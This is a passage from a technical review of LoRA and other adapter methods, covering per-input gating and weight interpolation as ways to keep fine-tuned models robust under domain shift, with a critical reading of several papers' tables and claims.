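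Random selection is a poor control for robustness under GRPO because it hardly changes the model, which therefore forgets little. Full LoRA stopped early would be a more informative control. In Sun and colleagues' supervised experiments, where the model did learn when random entries were trained, choosing entries by their gradients led to more forgetting than choosing them at random.

### Locating a shift in a driving planner

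Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, score layers by how they respond to the shift itself. They studied models that receive camera images and text and predict six future positions of a car. The planners learned in Boston or Pittsburgh and then had to drive in Singapore or Miami. The method, MoLaRx, finds the relevant layers as follows:

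1. Pair scenes from the new city with the most similar scenes from the old one. The experiments used 100 pairs.
2. Run the planner on both scenes. At one layer, overwrite the internal values for the new city's image with those from the old city.
3. Finish the run and measure how far the predicted route moves, in metres.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and do the same for the text.

Layers with a high image score get LoRA on their attention matrices, trained with a loss that makes the internal values for the two cities more alike. Of the remaining layers, those with a high text score get LoRA on all their matrices and are trained on labelled routes in the old city. The rest stay frozen. In the 28-layer Qwen2-VL, the method aligned layers 0–3, tuned layers 4–10 and froze the others. In PaliGemma2, it aligned 25 of the 26 layers, so it was hardly selective there.

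Cui and colleagues state that 100 pairs measure each score to within 0.6 m with 95% confidence. With the 20 m maximum distance that they assume, their formula actually gives

20 × √(ln 40 / 200) ≈ 2.7 m

which is more than the whole range of the scores, from 0 to 2.3 m. Reaching 0.6 m would take about 2,050 pairs. The formula allows for the worst case, so the true error is probably much smaller, and almost the same zones appeared with the second pair of cities. But the calculation doesn't support the claim that the zones are reliable.

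The results below show the average distance between predicted and actual positions in the new city, and how much this error differs from the error in the old city. "No adaptation" means the planner was not adjusted for the new city.

| Planner and new city | Error: no adaptation | Error: full LoRA | Error: MoLaRx | Gap: no adaptation | Gap: full LoRA | Gap: MoLaRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL, Singapore | 4.51 m | 4.28 m | 4.25 m | 2.55 m | 3.34 m | 3.15 m |
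| Qwen2-VL, Singapore | 5.02 m | 4.73 m | 4.63 m | 2.85 m | 2.97 m | 2.91 m |
| PaliGemma2, Singapore | 4.45 m | 4.62 m | 4.19 m | 2.63 m | 2.58 m | 2.34 m |
| LFM2-VL, Miami | 5.12 m | 4.77 m | 4.42 m | 3.25 m | 2.15 m | 1.88 m |
| Qwen2-VL, Miami | 4.95 m | 5.15 m | 4.98 m | 3.14 m | 1.40 m | 1.25 m |
| PaliGemma2, Miami | 4.72 m | 4.70 m | 4.51 m | 2.32 m | 2.50 m | 2.11 m |

MoLaRx lowered the error in the new city in five of the six cases. In all six, its error was also lower than that of a version of surgical fine-tuning with hand-picked layers, though only by 0.02 to 0.13 m.

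Cui and colleagues emphasise the gap between a planner's errors in the new and old cities, which is misleading because a planner can narrow it by getting worse in the old city. Qwen2-VL's gap for Miami shrank from 3.14 m to 1.25 m while its error there stayed almost the same, which implies that its error in Pittsburgh doubled, from 1.8 m to 3.7 m. Another table in the paper lists this planner's errors with MoLaRx as 4.2 m in Miami and 1.6 m in Pittsburgh, so at least one set of figures needs correcting or explaining. Planners trained only to make the two cities look alike had the smallest gaps, but their errors in the new city were 8 to 10 m.

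Choosing the zones at random widened the gap for Singapore by about 0.4 m, so the scores seem to be informative. But training the frozen layers as well widened it by at most 0.02 m. On this measure, almost all the benefit came from adapting the right layers in the right way rather than from freezing the others.

MoLaRx also adapts to a known shift. It doesn't need labelled routes from the new city, but it trains on inputs from the same scenes used to test it. The experiments don't show how a planner adjusted for Singapore would drive in a third city.

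### Are feedforward layers generally the better place?

*Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Liu and Sun, 2025) varied the position of adapters in an image Transformer while adapting it from ordinary photographs to DOTA, a collection of aerial images. Within a layer, accuracy ranged from 90.4% with adapters on the attention mechanism's key matrix to 92.8% with adapters on the feedforward part. Accuracy also rose with depth, from 86.5% in layer 1 to 90.5% in layer 11. But feedforward adapters did 0.6 points worse in layer 11 than in layer 10, so combining the two best settings didn't give the best result.

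The adapter's strength, the factor that scales its output, mattered far more than its position. With adapters on the key matrix, accuracy ranged from 8.1% to 91.1% depending on strength. Comparing positions at a single strength could therefore favour whichever position suits that strength.

Tian and colleagues respond by learning a separate strength γ for each position:

y = f(x) + γ · Δ(x)

where f is the original operation and Δ the adapter's contribution. Training alternates between the adapters, with γ fixed, and γ, on a random sample of the training data. A γ close to zero switches an adapter off, so this is a gradual version of Selective LoRA's gate, and it likewise stays the same for every input. Because the sample comes from the training data, it can't show which strengths would suit an unseen shift.

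The methods disagree about where to adapt, partly because they base the choice on different things:

| Study | Basis for the choice | When | Places favoured | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Accuracy in the new domain | After trial runs | Depends on the shift | Same new domain |
| Zuo and colleagues | Effect of switching off a layer | Before training | Mostly early layers, others by task | Familiar kinds of task |
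| Sehanobish and Lovering | Gradients of single entries | Before training | Layers 0–4, especially attention | Includes other mathematics tests |
| Cui and colleagues | Effect of swapping values between cities | Before adapting to the new city | Early and middle layers in two of three models | Same new city |
| Tian and colleagues | Accuracy at each position | After trial runs | Later layers, feedforward part | Same new domain |

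The results on aerial images favour feedforward adapters, as did Selective LoRA's gate, but the larger size of feedforward blocks may again explain some of this. In the 7B models of Sehanobish and Lovering, where every entry was a separate candidate, 80% to 84% of the entries chosen by S were in attention matrices, although those matrices held only 16% of the candidates. In the 3B models, 42% to 44% of the chosen entries were in attention matrices.

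Zuo and colleagues report that feedforward parts account for 58% of LoRA's measured effect, but they put all their adapters in the attention mechanism, so the feedforward parts were passing on changes made there. The feedforward share was also about as large in the model without LoRA. The figure is therefore weak evidence about where to put an adapter.

The best depth to adapt also seems to depend on the shift. When Lee and colleagues adapted CLIP to satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.0% for the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors. This agrees with the preference for later layers on aerial images. On tissue scans from a new hospital, the same CLIP architecture showed the reverse order, with 95.6% for the embedding layer alone, 92.3% for all layers and 87.5% for the last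 three.

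## Can an adapter be switched on and off for each input?

The methods in the last two sections fix which parts of a model to adapt before anyone uses it, so the model applies the same changes to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A per-input gate instead multiplies the adapter's correction by a factor that depends on the input:

y = W₀x + g(x) · BAx

The layer behaves as it did after pre-training when g(x) is 0, and like ordinary LoRA when g(x) is 1. Because g(x) changes with the input, nobody can merge the correction into the weights in advance, so a gated adapter always adds some computation. This extra computation would be pointless if plain LoRA already had little effect on unfamiliar inputs.

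### Does plain LoRA leave unfamiliar inputs alone?

Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025), in *LoRAtorio*, argue that an adapter often has less effect on inputs unlike its training data. If an input x is at right angles to all r rows of A, then Ax = 0 and the adapter adds nothing. They tested adapters for an image generator, including some that were each trained on one character. When the prompt described something outside an adapter's training data, the adapted model's output stayed closer to the original model's.

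Low rank makes it plausible that an adapter can be switched on and off for each input, if inputs point in all directions equally. A random input to a 4,096-wide matrix has only about 6% of its length in the 16 directions that affect a rank-16 adapter's output. For a rank-256 adapter on a 768-wide matrix, the figure is 58%.

The argument fails if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have a large component in common. Suppose every familiar input to a layer is (10, 1) and every unfamiliar one is (10, 0). An adapter that uses only the second number affects only familiar inputs, while one that uses only the first has the same effect on both. Either can fit the training data, which contain no unfamiliar inputs. But gradient descent changes A along the training input, (10, 1), so the trained adapter depends mostly on the first number. Ignoring A's random starting values, its effect on unfamiliar inputs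 is about 99% of its effect on familiar ones.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly constant effects of this kind in language models that apply what they learned from narrow fine-tuning data to quite different settings. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added one constant vector to every token, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly, without LoRA, produced the same kind of generalisation. The effect of an adapter like this doesn't weaken on unfamiliar inputs, which may be why narrow training can change a model's behaviour so widely.

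So plain LoRA is more likely to leave the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs unchanged when its rank is low and it responds to directions specific to the new domain, and less likely when one general change of behaviour is enough to fit the training data.

Even in image generation, adapters have some effect on unfamiliar inputs. Foteinopoulou and colleagues found that adapters changed the model's predictions when there was no prompt at all. Small unwanted effects can evidently add up. When the researchers merged every adapter in their collection into one model, including those irrelevant to the prompt, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, averaged 27.2, compared with 33.4 when they merged only the relevant adapters and 34.5 for the original model.

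### Routing around the adapter

*SLIM* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives each adapted layer eight LoRA adapters and two "identity" paths that add nothing. A small router scores all ten paths from the token's internal vector and activates only the highest-scoring few. If those are all identity paths, the adapters have no effect on that token.

The router trains along with the adapters on the new task, so it never sees an input that it ought to send around them. To compensate, SLIM groups the training inputs into clusters and records each cluster's centre and spread. For a new input, it finds the nearest centre and calculates D, the average distance from it in units of the cluster's spread. It then adds this amount to the score of each identity path:

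1 / max(3 − D, 0.0001) − 1

The amount is −0.5 at a distance of 1, zero at 2, +1 at 2.5 and +9 at 2.9. At 3 or more, it is +9,999, which forces the input onto the identity paths. If the training inputs follow a bell curve within each cluster, as SLIM assumes, a typical familiar input has a distance of about 0.8. The identity paths get a bonus only when an input is more than about two and a half times as far away as that.

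Han and colleagues trained OpenChat-8B, a chat model based on Llama 3, on three question-answering datasets and tested it on other tasks:

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 32.7% | 0% |
| MixLoRA (several adapters, no identity paths) | 55.4% | 20.5% |
| SLIM | 65.8% | 76.1% |

LoRA's score of zero on GSM8K probably doesn't mean the model lost all its ability to do arithmetic. DoRA also scored zero, and in the example Han and colleagues print, the DoRA model responded to a mathematics problem with an unrelated multiple-choice question.

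SLIM's per-input gate, which combines identity paths with a distance correction, accounts for only 2.6 points of its 10.4-point lead over MixLoRA on MMLU. Removing the adapters from the attention mechanism gave 2.3 points. The remaining 5.5 came from randomly setting rows and columns of the LoRA matrices to zero, which weakens the adapters equally for every input. Adding identity paths to MixLoRA without the distance correction gained just one point, so the router learned little by itself about when to use them.

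SLIM is also awkward to deploy. Han and colleagues note that standard software for running language models doesn't easily handle a mixture of adapters and identity paths.

### A memory for familiar phrases

Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, base the gate on the wording of the input. Their Engram Adapter stores trained vectors for short runs of tokens that occurred in the fine-tuning text. At each token, it works as follows:

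1. Take the last two tokens, the last three, and the three that end one token earlier.
2. Use four hash functions to turn each run into four slot numbers, one for each of four tables with 90,007 slots. Every slot has a vector and a flag that records whether the training text ever used it.
3. If the training text used all four slots for a run, retrieve their vectors. Otherwise, that run contributes nothing.
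4. Combine the retrieved vectors, scale the result by 0.2 and by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and add it to the token's internal vector.

This happens at four of the model's 36 layers. Only the adapter is trained, and only on the target domain. If no run in a text matches, the output is identical to the original model's.

Hou and Wang calculate that if the training text contains 10,000 different runs, a new run should match by accident with a probability of (10,000 / 90,007)⁴, or about 0.00015. But in text from another domain, 26% to 28% of tokens activated the memory, which they attribute to vocabulary shared by the domains and to correlations between the hash functions.

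In the published formula, the four hash functions differ only by a fixed offset, so a run that lands on a used slot in one table lands on a used slot in all four. If the code follows the formula, the four checks are equivalent to a single check, and the chance of an accidental match is 10,000 / 90,007, or about 11%, for each of the three runs.

The adapter nevertheless had little effect on unfamiliar text. On tokens that activated the memory, the correction averaged about 0.3% of the length of the internal vector. Fixing the learned gate at 1 raised the average to 0.5%, so the gate reduces the correction by less than half. These measurements cover only unfamiliar text, so they don't show whether the correction is much larger where it is wanted.

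The adapter has 154 million parameters for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 66 million for rank-32 LoRA. The adapter slowed text generation by about 22% in one test and by 9% to 11% in another, though Hou and Wang expect faster code to reduce the slowdown.

### Conditional activation or just a smaller update?

A gated adapter might forget little simply because it changes the model less. To check this, Hou and Wang compared the Engram Adapter with rank-64 LoRA at three learning rates. They trained Qwen3-8B to sort 10,000 news articles by topic, then tested it on medical, science and legal questions:

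| Method | News (trained) | Medical | Science | Legal (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.5% | 55.5% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 | 90.3% | 57.9% | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00001 | 87.0% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 61.1% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.000001 | 82.2% | 53.6% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Engram Adapter | 86.5% | 56.8% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

LoRA at the middle rate is the fairest comparison because it learned the news task about as well as the Engram Adapter. It did slightly better on the medical and science questions, so the Engram Adapter was ahead only on the legal tasks, by 11.5 points. LoRA at the lowest rate also scored 4 points below the Engram Adapter on the legal tasks, even though it learned much less about news.

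More than 40% of the 11.5-point lead comes from one legal task, deciding whether a law lets private individuals sue. LoRA's score on this task fell from 64.2% to 6.3%. Guessing "yes" or "no" would give about 50%, so the model must often have answered in a form the scoring rejected. Each result also comes from a single training run, and Hou and Wang acknowledge that the legal scores need repeated runs.

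The Engram Adapter's conditional parts don't seem to explain its good legal score. Removing the check for used slots gave 72.1%, and disabling the learned gate gave 71.9%, the same as the original model. Either part may be enough on its own, but no reported version removed both. The adapter also differs from LoRA in other ways, such as acting at only four layers with a small fixed scale. The experiment suggests that lowering LoRA's learning rate is not enough to match the adapter, but it doesn't show that conditional activation is the reason.

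The Engram Adapter had less of an advantage in repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B. After training on 1,000 news articles, it and rank-32 LoRA both kept an average of 99.4% of the original model's scores on other tasks, but LoRA gained 5.0 points on news and the Engram Adapter 2.8. After medical training, the Engram Adapter kept 100.1% and LoRA 99.7%, but LoRA again gained more (3.5 points against 2.1). Rank-64 LoRA was less reliable. In one of its three runs on news, accuracy on Python problems fell from 66.8% to 39.4%.

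### Using an adapter only when it is confident

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, use the adapted model's own uncertainty as the gate. Each of their adapters stores one document, such as the summary of a story, and teaches the model to answer questions as if that document were in the prompt. For each question, a search system picks the adapter whose document looks most relevant. The gate then decides whether to use it:

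1. The original model processes the question.
2. The adapter switches on, and the model gives a probability p(v) to every possible first token v of the answer.
3. The gate computes the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).
4. If H is below a threshold λ, the adapter stays on for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the original model writes the answer.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the first token and log N when N tokens are equally likely. The threshold was around 4, which corresponds to about 55 equally likely tokens if the logarithm is natural.

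The check adds about 1% to the computation because both models reuse the original model's processing of the question. Zheng and colleagues train their adapters to work with this shared processing.

They tested the gate on questions about stories, which need an adapter, and on commonsense questions, which don't. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the reference answer:

| Model | Test | Original model | Adapter always on | Adapter with gate |
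|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stories (ROUGE-1) | 13.1 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Commonsense | 47.8% | 37.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stories (ROUGE-1) | 15.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Commonsense | 85.2% | 72.4% | 79.4% |

The gate recovered about 80% of the lost commonsense accuracy in the small model and 55% in the larger one, with little effect on the story questions.

This test was fairly easy because Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold partly on training questions from the same commonsense dataset. Even so, about one decision in five was wrong, with both kinds of question weighted equally. The gate can also fail on a question the adapter can answer, if the answer could reasonably begin in many ways.

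### Choosing among many adapters

*LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same idea as LoRAtorio, that an adapter responds more strongly to familiar inputs. Its method, LoGo, attaches 260 adapters for different tasks to a language model and runs the input through once. It measures the length of each adapter's contribution, BAx, at one matrix in the last layer. It then combines the 20 adapters with the longest contributions, weighting each by its share of the total. A second version scores adapters by entropy instead. Neither version needs any training beyond that of the adapters.

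LoGo chooses between adapters but never falls back to the original model, because their weights always add up to 1. Two adapters with scores of 10 and 5 get weights of two-thirds and one-third, and so do two with scores of 0.10 and 0.05. An input that is unfamiliar to every adapter therefore still gets a full-strength mixture of them.

With Llama-3.1-8B, LoGo sometimes worked well on new tasks. On five programming tasks that none of the adapters had learned, the average score rose from 3.8 to 14.4, mostly because of a large gain in correcting faulty code. But on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 31.0% to 16.3%. On a set of short reasoning tasks, the average time per input rose from 0.47 to 2.08 seconds. The extra time matters less for long answers, because LoGo chooses adapters only once per input.

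Lee and colleagues argue that careful selection matters because an adapter for the wrong domain often makes a model worse than it was before fine-tuning. They tested three adapters on one another's tasks, with accuracy for the first two tasks and ROUGE-1 for creative writing:

| Test | Original model | Mathematics adapter | Medical adapter | Writing adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
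| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.1 | 0.6 |
| WritingPrompts (creative writing) | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |

Only two of the six mismatched results are lower than the original model's, both on GSM8K, while one is equal and three are slightly higher. The original model scored almost nothing on the first two tests, so a mismatched adapter could hardly lower accuracy there. The table shows that each adapter helps most on its own task, but it is weak evidence that the wrong adapter does harm. The drop in commonsense accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' experiments is better evidence of harm.

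### When falling back doesn't help

A gate has to work on the inputs that its training data leave out. Hou and Wang also added a learned gate to ordinary LoRA and trained both on the target domain alone. The model gave empty answers on the legal tasks at all three learning rates they tried. They suggest that the gate had no examples from which to learn when to close.

Telling very different subjects apart is easier. Hou and Wang scored each prompt by the share of its tokens that activated the memory, and set a cut-off that accepted 95% of new news prompts. This cut-off wrongly accepted at most 0.6% of the medical, science and legal prompts. A simple comparison of the original model's internal representations did slightly better, wrongly accepting at most 0.1%. However, every news prompt ended with the same instruction to choose the article's category. The memory may have activated partly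 in response to that instruction, so the method could miss a news article that comes with a differently worded request.

Domain shift is harder, because the task stays the same and the adapter may still be useful. Suppose a model learns to sort newspaper articles by topic and then receives social media posts. Let a be the adapted model's accuracy on the posts, b the original model's, and q the share of posts for which the gate opens. If the gate's decisions are unrelated to which model is right, the overall accuracy is

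q · a + (1 − q) · b

With invented values of 75% for a, 60% for b and 0.2 for q, the result is 63%, so the gate loses 12 of the 15 points that fine-tuning gained. If the adapted model scored only 45%, the result would be 57%, and the gate would prevent 12 of the 15 points of loss from fine-tuning. A good gate therefore has to predict whether the adapter will help, and knowing that an input is unfamiliar isn't enough to predict that. First-token entropy is a closer measure of whether the adapter will help than the input's wording is, but only if the model's confidence is reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

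The experiments with SLIM, the Engram Adapter and the entropy rule all measure performance on other tasks, so they don't show how a gate affects the trained task in a new domain. The CLIP results of Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues give a rough idea of what a gate could gain there, because rank-16 LoRA lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R but raised it on the other four shifted sets. Switching LoRA off for all of ImageNet-R and leaving it on for the rest would raise the five-set average from 60.7% to 61.3%. Switching it on only for ImageNet-V2, the set most like the training photographs, would leave the average at 60.7%. A gate that chose correctly for each image could do better, but there is more to recover in matching pictures with captions, where LoRA lost more.

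Falling back to the original model also works only if that model can do the task. DINO can't, so switching the adapter off would feed DINO's original features to a classifier trained on the adapted ones.

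## Can blending the adapted model with the original restore robustness?

A per-input gate has to decide, for each input, whether to use the adapter. A simpler option is to average the weights of the adapted and original models once, after training, and use the result for every input. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed this to recover the robustness that CLIP loses in full fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), sets every weight to

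W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁

W₀ is the original weight, W₁ is the fine-tuned weight, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The blend includes the classifier, whose original weights are CLIP's caption vectors for the class names. The result is a single network with the same size and speed as the original, whereas averaging the two models' outputs would require running both on every input.

These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, the model that Mai and colleagues also used, after full fine-tuning on all of ImageNet:

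| Test set | α = 0 (original) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.40 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.70 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 77.8% | 80.5% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 78.7% | 75.2% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 46.3% |
| ObjectNet | 53.0% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 55.0% | 49.6% |
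| ImageNet-A | 49.8% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 60.6% | 53.8% |

At α = 0.5, the blend scored 9.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model on shifted images and slightly higher on ImageNet. It also beat the original CLIP on all five shifted sets. With a larger CLIP model, blending at the same α raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 68.6% to 76.9% and ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%.

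Blending also improved accuracy under other kinds of shift. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 46.0% to 49.5%. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 89.7%. The original CLIP scored 95.8% on those frames, so blending recovered most of the accuracy lost to fine-tuning, but the blended model was still less accurate than the original.

### When does averaging weights work?

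Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. For example, a tiny network that computes y = v · w · x gives y = x when v = w = 1 and also when v = w = −1, but averaging these settings gives v = w = 0, which always outputs zero. Similarly, averaging real networks trained separately from random starting weights produces a network that does no better than guessing.

Blending works only if the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A fine-tuned model starts from the original and often stays close enough for this to hold. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that the blend's accuracy at every α was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. They could not fully explain this and left open how the loss on familiar images relates to the loss on shifted images along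 the line.

When fine-tuning changes only the classifier, it is easier to see why a blend can beat both models, because the blend's scores are exactly (1 − α) times the original model's scores plus α times the fine-tuned model's. Suppose that for one sketch the original model gives "violin" a score of 5 and "guitar" a score of 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 4. At α = 0.5 the blend gives them 4 and 3, so it predicts "violin", as the original model does, because the original model's scores differ by 3 and the fine-tuned model's by only 1.

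With CLIP, the original model had larger gaps between its top two scores than the fine-tuned classifier on shifted images, and smaller gaps on ImageNet. So even with a fixed α, the model better suited to an image tended to have more influence on the answer, which is roughly the purpose of a per-input gate.

### Scaling an adapter

With LoRA, the fine-tuned matrix is W₁ = W₀ + BA, so interpolation becomes

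(1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + αBA

Blending a LoRA model with the original therefore means multiplying its update, BA, by α. Multiplying both A and B by α would give α²BA instead. Blending weakens the whole update, whereas shrinking intruder dimensions weakens only selected directions.

The equivalence also requires interpolating everything else that training changed, especially the classifier. Setting α to 0 for the LoRA updates but keeping the new classifier would apply a classifier trained on the adapted model's features to the original model's features. With DoRA, scaling BA alone isn't enough because the trained column lengths would remain, but the merged DoRA matrix can be computed and averaged with W₀.

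Some models, such as DINO, have no original classifier to interpolate with. For these models, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a linear-probed model as the original and blends it with a model that was linear-probed and then fully fine-tuned.

A bottleneck adapter needs different treatment because the original network has no corresponding weights. If D reduces the vector h, U expands it again and σ is the nonlinear function, the module outputs h + Uσ(Dh). Mai and colleagues scale the part that the module adds:

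h + αUσ(Dh) = (1 − α)h + α(h + Uσ(Dh))

The right-hand side averages the features with and without the module. With LoRA, averaging features at one layer is the same as averaging weights, because the layer's output is linear in its weights, but if there is a nonlinear function in between, no single blended weight matrix gives the same result. The average also applies only at that point in the network, since it changes the input to every later module.

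### Blended full fine-tuning overtakes PEFT

Mai and colleagues applied interpolation to all the models in their CLIP experiment, where every PEFT method had beaten full fine-tuning under shift by at least 12 points. Interpolation improved the PEFT models on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but it improved full fine-tuning so much more that the blended, fully fine-tuned model beat the blended PEFT models on both. They plot these results as curves without listing the accuracies, so the size of the final gap is hard to judge.

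Results from other studies are consistent with this. In experiments by Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, the best adapter, gated LoRA at rank 32, averaged 61.0% on the five shifted sets and scored 80.4% on ImageNet. Blended full fine-tuning reached 63.0% and 81.7% in the table above. The original CLIP scores in the two studies are almost identical, so both probably started from the same model. However, the adapters were not blended, and blending would probably have improved them too.

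Mai and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possible reason is that a PEFT model is usually closer to the original, so blending the two helps less.

Wortsman and colleagues also provide evidence that the learning rate contributed to PEFT's original lead. When they fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Higher rates generally reduced accuracy under shift more. Mai and colleagues used the higher of these two rates, although they trained on fewer images.

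PEFT is therefore the more robust choice mainly for people who don't blend their models. For those who do, its advantage is that it takes less memory and storage. Full fine-tuning needs memory for the gradients of every weight, and keeping α adjustable means storing a full set of unblended fine-tuned weights for each task. With LoRA, changing α means changing one number. This saving may not matter much for an image encoder with 86 million parameters, but full fine-tuning may be impractical for a language model with many billions, and Mai and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover such models.

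### R-Adapter

*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R-Adapter, an adapter with blending built in. It places one module after the attention mechanism and another after the feedforward part of each layer in both of CLIP's encoders. Each module turns a vector z into z + Rz, where R is a trained matrix. Because the module is linear, one can merge it into the preceding weight matrix, W₀, which becomes (I + R)W₀, where I is the identity matrix.

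In the main version R has full rank, so the method trains 20.5 million parameters in a model of about 150 million. That is a lot for PEFT, but about a quarter of what full fine-tuning of the image encoder trains. The method combines three kinds of averaging:

1. During training, each module switches off at random with a probability of 0.2. When it is on, its contribution is multiplied by 1.25, so the average contribution stays the same.
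2. A running average of R keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each step and takes 0.1% from the current one. The final model uses this average.
3. After training, R is multiplied by α, which gives (I + αR)W₀ = (1 − α)W₀ + α(I + R)W₀. This is ordinary weight interpolation.

Kim and colleagues also changed the image-and-caption loss. Their version allows several captions in a batch to match the same image, as happens when two images belong to the same class, and requires a margin between matching and mismatched pairs.

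Kim and colleagues compared R-Adapter with other methods on two sizes of CLIP. ViT-B/32 is like ViT-B/16 but divides each image into larger patches. A uniform soup averages the weights of many fine-tuned models, apparently 72 here, judging by the parameter count. Mask-Fill, from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), trains the model to stay consistent with the original on altered images. WiSE-FT and R-Adapter use α = 0.5 here, but Kim and colleagues give no value for blended FLYP.

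| Method | ViT-B/32: ImageNet | ViT-B/32: shifted | ViT-B/16: ImageNet | ViT-B/16: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 63.4% | 48.7% | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% | 80.7% | 52.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 76.6% | 52.4% | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.6% | – | – |
| Mask-Fill | 77.5% | 53.1% | 82.4% | 63.3% |
| FLYP, blended | – | – | 82.9% | 63.1% |
| R-Adapter | 77.7% | 54.3% | 82.0% | 64.8% |

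R-Adapter had the highest average under shift on both models, beating WiSE-FT by about 2 points on each. With the larger CLIP mentioned earlier, both methods scored 86.8% on ImageNet, and R-Adapter led by 2.0 points under shift. The soup was more accurate on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, its closest copy, but it required training many full models.

So an adapter can do better than blended full fine-tuning, contrary to what Mai and colleagues' results might suggest. But most of R-Adapter's robustness comes from the blending, as Kim and colleagues found by adding the steps separately on ViT-B/32:

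| Version | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Modules alone | 77.5% | 47.7% |
| With random switching and running average | 77.9% | 49.9% |
| With interpolation only | 76.5% | 53.5% |
| With all three | 76.6% | 53.7% |
| With all three and the full new loss | 77.7% | 54.3% |

Interpolation alone gave 5.8 of the 6.6 points gained under shift. The other two kinds of averaging added only 0.2 points on top of interpolation, although removing random switching from the final recipe lowered performance by one point. The new loss mostly restored the ImageNet accuracy lost through interpolation.

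AdaptFormer and RepAdapter scored only about 48% under shift in the same experiment. Kim and colleagues tested them without interpolation, so the comparison doesn't show that R-Adapter's modules are better. Blending either one with the original model might have given a similar gain.

Plain LoRA became much less robust at very high ranks in Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues' experiments, but R-Adapter did better at a higher rank. It scored 72.5% on ImageNet and 51.7% under shift at rank 4, compared with 77.7% and 54.3% at full rank. High rank therefore isn't harmful in itself, at least when training and blending limit the update.

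The method also worked with only 16 training images per class, where a rank-1 version averaged 61.6% on ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A. The four scores Kim and colleagues report for the original CLIP on these datasets average 59.5%, so the gain was about 2 points. Their listed CLIP average of 58.4% would imply a gain of about 3 points, but it also includes ObjectNet.

### Recent work on reasoning and adversarial attacks

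Researchers have also used interpolation to keep language models' answers varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) aims to combine the variety found early in fine-tuning with the accuracy reached later. The blended models were more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts. Reinforcement learning from a blended model also reached higher single-attempt accuracy with less data. However, these tests measure mathematical reasoning, not robustness to domain shift.

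Adversarial attacks remain a separate problem. According to Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, existing methods for fine-tuning CLIP-like models improve at most two of ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness. They attribute this to three causes: the weights move too far from the original model, small weight changes raise the loss sharply, and the features change when the images change.

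Their method, GRACE, addresses each cause. It trains with LoRA to stay close to the original model. It makes the loss less sensitive by training the model to perform well even after harmful low-rank changes to its weights. It also adds a penalty that keeps features aligned across shifts.

Chopra and colleagues present GRACE as resolving the trade-off, based on tests with ViT-B/32 on shifted versions of ImageNet and on eight other datasets with and without attacks. The first remedy, low rank, doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to CLIP, because a low-rank update can still be large. Scaling the update by α would control the distance more directly, but moving back towards CLIP can't be expected to make the model resistant to attacks, because CLIP wasn't resistant to them either.

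### Choosing α without shifted data

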